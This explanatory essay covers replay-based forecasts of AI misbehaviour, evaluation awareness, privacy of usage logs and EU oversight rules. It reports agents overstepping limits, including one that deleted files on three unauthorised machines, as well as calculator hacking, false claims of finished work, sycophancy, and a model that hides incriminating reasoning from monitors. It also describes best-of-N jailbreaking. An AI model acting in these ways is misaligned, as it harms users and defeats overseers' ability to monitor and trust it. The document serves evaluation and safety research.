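The researchers also found that misbehaviour rates varied from week to week with the same model in use. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, this variation was greater than the difference between one model and the next. Some of it may come from updates to the system prompt rather than changes in what people asked. The variation suggests that it would be better to draw openings from the latest traffic, rather than from long periods as the researchers did.

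### Whether the model can tell it is a test

Replay should also reduce evaluation awareness, because the prompts came from real users. OpenAI has warned elsewhere that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being evaluated in three ways. They first gave a separate copy of the model complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of replayed ones. The traditional tests ranged from mathematics competitions to scenarios that tempt a model to scheme against its developers. They were often recognisable from their format,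 such as exam-style questions or requests to produce a file called "solution.py". In most of the real conversations that the model mislabelled, people were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

The other two measures were based on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it replies. GPT-5.2 stated that someone was testing its alignment in 1.2 to 26.8% of alignment evaluations, but in 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone might grade or oversee it, which the researchers call metagaming, in 62 to 76% of alignment evaluations and 0.12% of real conversations. The rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations on all three measures.

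The first measure shows whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considered the possibility while answering. The reasoning measures are closer to the actual concern, and they also show a very large difference between traditional tests and replay.

This result has two limitations. The researchers replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations with GPT-5.2, so every earlier reply was in the model's own style. A new model has to continue from another model's replies and might detect the difference in style. The comparison also did not include Challenging Prompts, the tests that replay is supposed to improve on. OpenAI says many of its own evaluations already use real traffic and don't have this realism problem, so replay probably adds the most realism for developers who invent their prompts.

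### Agents that use tools

An AI agent is harder to replay than a chatbot. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other computers hundreds of times in one task, and each result affects what it does next. The files have usually changed since the original task. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. When the agent issued a command, the simulator generated the output the computer would probably have returned. It had access to the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only versions of network services.

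To check the realism, a model compared the real and simulated continuations of each task and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra resources, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other, so the judge wasn't weak, but the simulator had been tuned against that same judge. When OpenAI repeated the comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol with the newer model as judge, it chose the simulated version 42% of the time.

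Replay has since produced some useful warnings about agents. Before using GPT-5.5 more widely within the company, OpenAI found that it was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, nearly always in minor ways. Analysts grouped the flagged tasks by the user's situation and what the agent had done wrong, much as Clio groups conversations. They found that GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what it could change, and acted when the user had only asked a question.

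For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast an increase in severity 3 conduct, which covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. Monitoring of real internal use showed increases of similar size. In one case, a user had authorised the deletion of three remote machines. When the agent couldn't find them, it chose three others and deleted files on those, possibly destroying unsaved work. OpenAI said such conduct remained rare in absolute terms. The agreement between forecast and monitoring is good evidence for the method, although some replayed tasks came from staff already using an early version of Sol, so the prediction was not purely a forecast.

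### Public chats instead of private logs

Only OpenAI can replay its own traffic, so Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could do something similar. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The resulting estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Using them to predict which of two models would misbehave more gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

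Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. Replaying WildChat with GPT-5.1 reproduced calculator hacking at about its real rate, so an outsider could have discovered the fault from public data. Across the study, 95% of predictions fell within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. Sheahan and Carroll call the predictions surprisingly accurate, but they are only precise enough to distinguish a rare fault from a common one, not to detect that a rate has doubled.

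With WildChat, errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents and tools as for the other kinds. These six include lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. WildChat contains little work with agents or tools. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader made the estimates only slightly worse on average. The error for misleading behaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without seeing that the model had doubts.

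Anybody can give the same public conversations to models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to check the replies for misalignment. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in invented conversations, and the two rankings of those models almost matched (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary chats reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary failures. They also worry that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge gave nearly the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

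### What one reply can't show

A replay stops after a single reply from the new model, so it doesn't show how the user would respond. If a new model gradually drew people into false beliefs, the harm would depend on how they reacted to each of its replies. Replay can start from the fortieth message of a long conversation, but the earlier replies are the old model's, so it can't show how the new model would have shaped the conversation up to that point. Replay is therefore most likely to miss faults like the persecution beliefs that Anthropic found growing over 30 or 50 exchanges.

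Williams and colleagues tried simulating several exchanges in early experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve their estimates. They had little reason to expect an improvement, since most of their 20 kinds of misbehaviour can occur in a single reply. In a later account of incidents with long-running agents, OpenAI argued that a useful evaluation should match the "horizon length" of real use, meaning how long tasks last. OpenAI's simulated users and chat replay have complementary weaknesses, since simulated users react to the new model but aren't real people.

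Old conversations also contain few requests for things that the old model couldn't do. If a new model gains the ability to manage someone's bank account, replaying last month's chats will reveal almost nothing about how it handles money. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence about large jumps in capability, and they note that even a cleverly skewed sample of old conversations wouldn't help with rare disasters caused by new abilities. OpenAI puts the method's practical limit at faults that occur in about one message in 200,000, and continues to use red-teaming for anything rarer.

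The graders also rely on the model's reasoning. OpenAI, for example, defines a fabricated fact as something that a model presents as true although its chain of thought indicates otherwise. If models stop writing down such thoughts, the measured rate will fall whether or not they have become more honest. This may have affected OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports in the same system card that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there. The evidence for this comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and Astra also did better on other alignment tests, so its behaviour probably did improve. But if the monitor read Astra's reasoning as it had read Sol's, part of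 the drop in flags may only mean that Astra's misbehaviour is harder to see.

### Whether replay would have caught the April 2025 update

The paper doesn't test whether replay would have caught the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update, and sycophancy is not among its 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Even so, the update seems a good case for replay. Its flattery was obvious in single replies, so testers wouldn't have needed to simulate whole conversations. The fault was probably common, and people were already asking the old model about their poems, plans and marriages. A replay of a few thousand such conversations would almost certainly have contained plenty of flattery, though if ChatGPT's memory of each user made the problem worse, the replay would have had to reproduce that memory too.

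Even if replay had reproduced the sycophancy, OpenAI might not have noticed it. The company already had the new model's replies to real users from its A/B test and still missed the problem. Without a sycophancy grader, replay would have produced similar flattering replies, and detection would have depended on the audit. A model told to look for any new misbehaviour might well have flagged praise for sacrificing three cows to save a toaster. But it might also have dismissed thousands of milder compliments as friendliness, particularly since the version of GPT-4o already in use flattered people too.

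Replay's forecasts for the two tracked categories closest to sycophancy do not inspire much confidence. One category covers replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and the other covers replies that encourage unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. Replay predicted that GPT-5.4's rates would be slightly lower than GPT-5.2's in both. The actual rate rose from 3.5 to 5.2 per 100,000 replies in the first category and from 12.6 to 32.1 in the second, three times the forecast.

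Replay with a sycophancy grader would very probably have revealed the change before anyone outside OpenAI used the model, and replay without one might have revealed it too. If OpenAI still has the withdrawn model and conversations from early 2025, it could find out by replaying those conversations with the model, as it did for calculator hacking, and giving the replies to an auditor whose instructions don't mention flattery.

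### A different privacy bargain

Replay uses people's conversations more directly than Clio does, because it needs the text itself. The new model can't respond to a summary as it would to a person. OpenAI uses only conversations from people who allow it to improve its models with their data. Before the replay, software removes account identifiers and anything else it recognises as identifying. The company publishes only overall rates and statistical comparisons.

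Those published rates reveal much less than Clio's written descriptions. It is hard to see how an attacker could learn someone's diagnosis from the statement that 12 replies in 100,000 contained violence. The risk lies inside the company, where nearly complete conversations pass through an unreleased model, graders and an audit. Removing a name wouldn't disguise the village teacher with multiple sclerosis if the rest of her message remained. Williams and colleagues report no test like Clio's audits to measure how often identifying details survive, so users have to trust OpenAI's software and its control over who can see the data.

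Removing identifying details to protect users can also distort the measurements, which could make the forecasts less accurate. GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate more facts than GPT-5.4 when it continued old ChatGPT conversations, but OpenAI suspected that its de-identification software was causing false alarms, possibly more for one model than the other. If names and places are missing from a question, a model may fill them in, and a grader may then count them as fabrications.

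### Forecasts in the 2026 system cards

OpenAI has included results from replay in each of its main system cards since March 2026. It introduced them as a pilot in the GPT-5.4 card. In the GPT-5.5 card, it described the method as experimental and acknowledged that the estimates were sometimes significantly biased. By GPT-5.6, it was publishing forecasts of how each rate would change and measuring how well replay reproduced known rates for the previous model. The median error in that check was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misleading behaviour.

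OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much forbidden content as GPT-5.5. It singled out a predicted 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall of roughly 40% in poor responses on mental health. It also predicted that Sol would misrepresent its work about 30% less often. The company tested each change at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance. It found no calculator hacking in the replay. That result is more reassuring than it would otherwise be after the 21-fold miss with GPT-5.4, because OpenAI has since rebuilt much of the replay software.

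The rebuilding makes the forecasts hard to check over time. The estimated rate of harassment was about 47 per 100,000 replies in the GPT-5.4 card, 56 in the GPT-5.5 card and 8.6 in the GPT-5.6 card. The way of measuring harassment must have changed before the last estimate, because the GPT-5.6 card reports no significant change in harassment between GPT-5.5 and Sol.

For the same reason, OpenAI could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened after release. That comparison is the fifth step of the method and the only one that shows whether the other four worked. So far OpenAI has published the full comparison for only one set of blind forecasts, those for GPT-5.4. It says it will prioritize making the comparison possible in future system cards.

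## Whose conversations are left out, and who can verify the results

Even that comparison covered only part of what people do with OpenAI's models. Williams and colleagues excluded people who had opted out of letting OpenAI use their data to improve its models, Temporary Chats (which ChatGPT keeps out of a user's history), conversations with file attachments, and all traffic from OpenAI's employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and the API. They say their rates best represent the traffic that remained.

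Anthropic's published samples have similar gaps. The Clio study of how people use Claude covered a million conversations on the Free and Pro plans. Tamkin and colleagues left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, and organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic from storing their data.

### What each exclusion could hide

Let v be the share of a model's use that a sample could have included, r_in the rate of a fault there, and r_out its rate in everything else. The overall prevalence is

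P = v × r_in + (1 − v) × r_out

and the sample gives an estimate only of r_in. Suppose that consumer chats make up 60% of a model's use and contain the fault 0.1% of the time, while the business traffic contains it 1% of the time. The overall rate is then 0.46%, almost five times what the sample shows. An analyst who knew nothing about the business traffic could say only that the overall rate was somewhere between 0.06% and 40.06%.

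One can often guess which way an exclusion will bias the result. People presumably choose a temporary chat for things they don't want on record, such as an illness or an affair. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic found far more sycophancy than average in relationship advice, so leaving out the most private conversations probably makes a model look better than it is. Two of the faults OpenAI tracked, reinforcing delusions and encouraging unhealthy dependence, seem particularly likely in such chats.

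The effect of excluding people who opted out is harder to guess. Someone who refuses to share data may be a lawyer protecting a client, a programmer who dislikes being tracked, or a fraudster. They probably ask for different things, and no published figure shows how the model treats them.

A sample of chats without attachments excludes some faults, such as misquoting an uploaded contract, misreading an uploaded blood test, or obeying an instruction hidden in a document. OpenAI left out chats with attachments because of technical limits in its software, so this gap may be temporary.

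API traffic differs because another company writes the system prompt. A companion app might tell the model to be affectionate and never contradict the user, and a model that is fairly frank in ChatGPT might flatter people there. Anthropic runs Clio on some of its API traffic for safety investigations, but Tamkin and colleagues share no results from those runs.

### Agents inside companies

The gap matters most for agents that work inside companies. They may have access to customer records, payment systems or live servers, where a mistake can do damage before anyone reads the transcript. They are also the newest use, so there is little past traffic to help predict their faults.

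Most of the evidence OpenAI has published about such agents comes from its own staff's use of them. The replay study used roughly 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, limited to those for which OpenAI still had the complete state of the code. These employees know the models well and may notice a bad step quickly, which would make the agent look safer than it would be elsewhere. But they may also give it unusually long and ambitious tasks, which would make it look less safe. A hospital's billing department has different software, different rules about what an agent may access or change, and staff who can't read the code it writes. The OpenAI results show that a simulator can convincingly reproduce one company's work, but they can't establish how often an agent would misbehave in the hospital.

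### Thirty days of logs

Some of this traffic is missing because nobody keeps it. Many regulated businesses want zero data retention, under which a developer's automated systems check each request and then discard it. That leaves no conversation for Clio to cluster or for a new model to continue.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped accepting this arrangement for its strongest models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires the company to keep all prompts and replies from Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, on every platform. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

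Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If each variation has a 1% chance of success, 300 of them give the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A filter that checks each request separately has no record of the others. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be spread over many sessions that each look innocent.

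Under the policy, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored text by default. A few approved reviewers can open it in controlled circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged it. Each access goes into a log that they can't alter. Reuters' Juby Babu reported that Anthropic keeps flagged material for up to two years. Babu also cited a report by The Verge that Microsoft had limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the new rule.

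Other customers understood the security argument but still couldn't accept the rule. Banks, hospitals and law firms would have had to rewrite contracts and tell their own clients that another company now held their data. Many are also bound by laws on who may see privileged legal papers or drug safety reports. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says these firms objected to who would do the review, not to the review itself. It also notes that Anthropic argued for keeping data for a meaningful period without showing why that should be 30 days.

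Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could harm its business, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related conversations and sends OpenAI a narrow warning without the text.

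### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In September, Anthropic announced its own compromise. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets a business keep the logs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated monitors scan a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen passwords. They send any warning to the customer, whose staff decide what to do.

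A public beta followed in late November. In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Bloomberg's Rachel Metz reports that customers must still keep the data for 30 days and that software run by the cloud provider occasionally scans it for 15 minutes at a time. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't open the conversations behind it. Until the system is available to everyone, Anthropic's *Covered Models* allows eligible customers to use the Fable models with zero retention for internal applications, so for now some of the most sensitive use leaves no logs to study.

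The system does look for one kind of fault in the model itself. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), it can flag agents that go beyond what their users intended, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. A developer would want to compare how often that happens in real use with how often it happened in testing.

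The alerts alone won't reveal this. Anthropic could count them, but it can't read the conversations to find out which were false alarms, and when a fault is rare, most alerts may be false. Customers will find out when they investigate, so the count becomes useful only if they report back. The monitors also search for serious dangers that Anthropic has already named, so an agent that falsely claims to have tested its code probably wouldn't trigger an alert. Clio groups ordinary consumer conversations, but nothing in the announced design does this for business ones, so customers will have to discover most unexpected faults themselves.

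Still, customers who hold their own logs could help measure faults without handing over the logs. Suppose 100 companies each run the same grader on 10,000 agent tasks and report only the number of flags, with differentially private noise at an ε of 1. If a fault occurs in 0.1% of tasks and the grader is accurate, each company has about ten cases, and the noise changes its count by about 1.4. Across all the companies, the errors partly cancel, leaving a combined error of about 14 in a total of 1,000. Anthropic would get a precise rate for these million tasks, and no company would reveal its exact count. The companies that volunteered might be unusually careful, but their counts would still be much better evidence than a sample with no businesses.

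Developers may soon have access to even less conversation data. Metz reports that OpenAI is testing private inference, which would hide prompts and replies from the company even while its models process them. Any grading would then have to happen inside the protected system, using questions OpenAI had chosen in advance.

### Three outside studies of Claude

Readers can at least see the exclusions, but it is harder for them to tell whether a company has described the remaining conversations correctly, because only the company has them. On 26 August 2026, Anthropic announced a pilot in which three outside groups had designed their own studies of Claude's users. Anthropic believes these are the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

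Each group wrote its own questions. Anthropic ran each set on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 and shared only the resulting clusters and counts.

Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied what work people bring to Claude, how much of it they do themselves, and where the collaboration fails. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, an article on a data-privacy site, reports a sample of 249,834 conversations and 17 facets. More than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, which affect other people or are hard to undo, although earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. People were most likely to bring these tasks to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money.

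In nearly three-quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted, and they usually adapted what it wrote instead of copying it. Friction was common but often useful, because a failed first attempt made people explain what they wanted.

The "more than half" figure calls for some caution, because plenty of routine work affects other people, such as emailing a colleague, and because Claude decided which tasks qualified. But if the figure is even roughly right, a test set full of puzzles and trivia leaves out much of what people rely on the model for.

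The University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab studied how people feel while using Claude and how those feelings relate to its behaviour. In the lab's early results, people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, pushed back more where it refused or disagreed, and were more intellectually engaged where it was eccentric. The lab also compared people's absorption, frustration and enjoyment with those in a separate study of everyday web browsing and found similar patterns.

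These are correlations within conversations, so Claude may have been warm because the user was already cheerful. But they fit what happened when OpenAI judged the GPT-4o update by users' reactions.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, asked how much time coding agents save and whether newer models save more. It used conversations from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and Anthropic chose a period that included the release of a new model so that METR could compare usage before and after. In an earlier analysis, METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), it had defined a time savings factor:

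time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

A job that would take three hours alone and one hour with the agent has a factor of 3. For the pilot, METR took Claude's guesses of how long tasks would have taken without AI and compared them to how long the tasks took with different Claude models. Its preliminary finding is that newer models are significantly faster.

METR checked Claude's guesses against tasks from an earlier study in which developers' real times were known, and the two were correlated. The correlation is better evidence that Claude ranks tasks correctly by length than that it gets the size of the savings right. If Claude always guessed twice the true time, the correlation would be perfect, but every estimated time-savings factor would be double the true one. That error wouldn't affect a comparison between two models if people gave both the same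 kind of work, but they may not have, since people tend to try harder jobs on a model they expect to be better.

All the users in METR's sample had personal subscriptions and had opted to let Anthropic train on their data, so the study can't show how much time an agent saves inside a large company. Only Stanford had finished its write-up when Anthropic announced the pilot.

### How independent the studies were

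The groups had real freedom in what they asked and concluded. Their contracts let Anthropic review their work only for user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The groups are allowed to publish results that embarrass the company. Anthropic did ask for some corrections to the write-ups' descriptions of how Insights works.

Anthropic controlled nearly everything else. It chose groups it already knew and trusted, paid for the runs, drew the samples and supplied the model that labelled them. Its staff then read every cluster before passing any on. Anthropic says they redacted or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the open-ended clusters in each study, which contained about 3 to 4% of the conversations, and told the researchers why.

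These are small shares, but the missing clusters are unusually relevant to safety testing. Anthropic let the groups see most descriptions of misuse but withheld those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. It is sensible not to publish such instructions, but those clusters are also where the safety training may have failed, so an outsider comparing real failures with Anthropic's red-teaming results would lack the best evidence.

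Anthropic also removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading clusters. It may well have been right, but nobody outside Anthropic can check, because the public data are exactly what the groups received, without the removed results.

Those data are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Anyone can download them and test whether Stanford's conclusions follow from its clusters. They can't test whether the clusters follow from the conversations. (The Imperial College audit of the same data looked for exposed users and didn't assess whether the labels were accurate.)

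The pilot is therefore independent research on Anthropic's measurements, but it verifies them only weakly. None of the groups tried to replicate a published Anthropic finding, such as the 25% rate of sycophancy in relationship advice, or to compare Anthropic's pre-release tests with real use. METR came closest to a replication, since its question resembled one that Anthropic's economists had studied. But Anthropic put the two teams in touch, and METR's results depend on the judgements of Anthropic's model.

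A stronger check is possible without anyone reading private chats. An outside group could write a thousand artificial conversations, include flattery in a number known only to the group, and have Anthropic mix them unread into the next sample. If the graders were accurate, the system's count of flattering conversations would rise by about that number. Anthropic could also let an auditor bound by confidentiality check a few hundred labels against the original conversations, using only those from people who had agreed to it. Without such checks, outsiders must rely on the company's word or on public substitutes such as WildChat, which gave rougher forecasts than OpenAI's private traffic.

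Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive and hasn't decided how far it can expand the programme, so it will probably still ask most of the questions about Claude's users for some time.

### Did users agree to this?

The people in these samples didn't volunteer for a study. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to analyse aggregated and anonymised conversations. Few people read such policies, and someone who asks Claude about a miscarriage is unlikely to expect another copy of Claude to summarise the conversation for researchers. Anthropic restricted METR's sample to people who had opted in to model training, but mentions no such condition for the Stanford and Oxford samples. WildChat's users had to give consent on two screens, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid people for their chat histories.

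Tamkin and colleagues accept that people may find a system like Clio invasive and lose trust in AI assistants. They reply that Anthropic has described the system openly, protects users' data, and publishes findings that serve the public even when doing so could help competitors. They also consulted experts in privacy and civil liberties, and as a result tested Clio in more languages and explained its privacy protections more clearly. These experts also raised concerns about government access to the data, which are reasonable because the safety version of Clio can link a topic to the accounts that discussed it.

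Telling people about the practice is a good answer to a charge of secrecy, but it doesn't give them a choice. The limits on the analysis can also change. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Clio did not support analysis by geography, and they listed this as a safeguard. Two years later, Anthropic sampled conversations from the United States for its study of the midterm elections. The sampling seems harmless, but users who had accepted the 2024 description had not agreed to it.

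Asking everyone for permission first would also exclude people who refused or ignored the question. WildChat shows how unusual the people who agree can be. A prominent setting that lets people keep their chats out of research would probably exclude far fewer people, and Anthropic could publish the share who used it.

*Grounding AI Policy* (2024), which Gabriel Nicholas wrote for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights organisation, argues that researchers should have access to records of AI use. Without that access, the companies alone decide which questions the records are used to answer.

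European data-protection law lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that people's own rights don't outweigh, although stricter rules apply to subjects such as health. The company still needs consent or another legal basis if it publishes only anonymous results, because making personal data anonymous is itself a use of personal data.

Anthropic says it follows draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, for the results it publishes. By Anthropic's summary, data is anonymous only if it contains no combination of attributes unique to one person, can't be matched to other information about that person, and doesn't allow anyone to draw a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual.

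All three tests protect individuals, so data can pass them and still expose a group. Suppose a published cluster shows that speakers of a minority language often ask how to leave their country. The cluster identifies nobody, but a hostile government could use it against everyone who speaks the language. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this kind of harm and propose regular audits and better models to address it. Neither seems well suited to it, because an audit that looks for identifiable people would pass the cluster.

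Anthropic's 2026 threat model also counts a sensitive fact about a small, recognisable group, such as one local congregation, as a breach. It treats general patterns in larger groups as legitimate research and leaves any concerns to the people who design and approve each study. This is defensible, because banning findings about large groups would rule out nearly all such research. But it makes approval important, and in the pilot Anthropic's own legal and privacy teams gave that approval. Adding an outside reviewer, ideally one who knows the communities being studied, would be a modest improvement.

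### What EU law requires after release

Nearly everything described so far is voluntary. The main legal duties come from the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them with fines on 2 August 2026.

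The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Signing it is voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused but is still bound by the Act.

The Code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to monitoring their models after release. They must gather information about a model's abilities, tendencies and effects, and use it to judge whether the risks are still acceptable. The Code suggests many methods, including user feedback, incident reports, rewards for finding faults and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. Signatories can choose among these, so they don't have to use replay or a system like Clio. They must also give independent evaluators free access to their models for this monitoring, but that doesn't give the evaluators access to records of how people use the models.

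The Code comes fairly close to requiring developers to compare test results with real use. A developer sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, and must update it when there are good grounds to think the explanation no longer holds, such as evidence that the model's evaluations don't carry over to the real world. If monitoring showed that a model helped with cyberattacks far more often than the tests had suggested, the developer would almost certainly have to update the report.

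But the Code doesn't require a developer to forecast how often a fault will occur, measure it again after release with the same grader and publish the difference, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4. The risks every signatory must assess are also extreme: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A chatbot's tendency to blame a user's husband too readily would count as harmful manipulation only if the effect were severe and widespread. Signatories send their reports to the AI Office and must publish a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, so a regulator may learn that a test failed to predict real use without users or outside researchers finding out.
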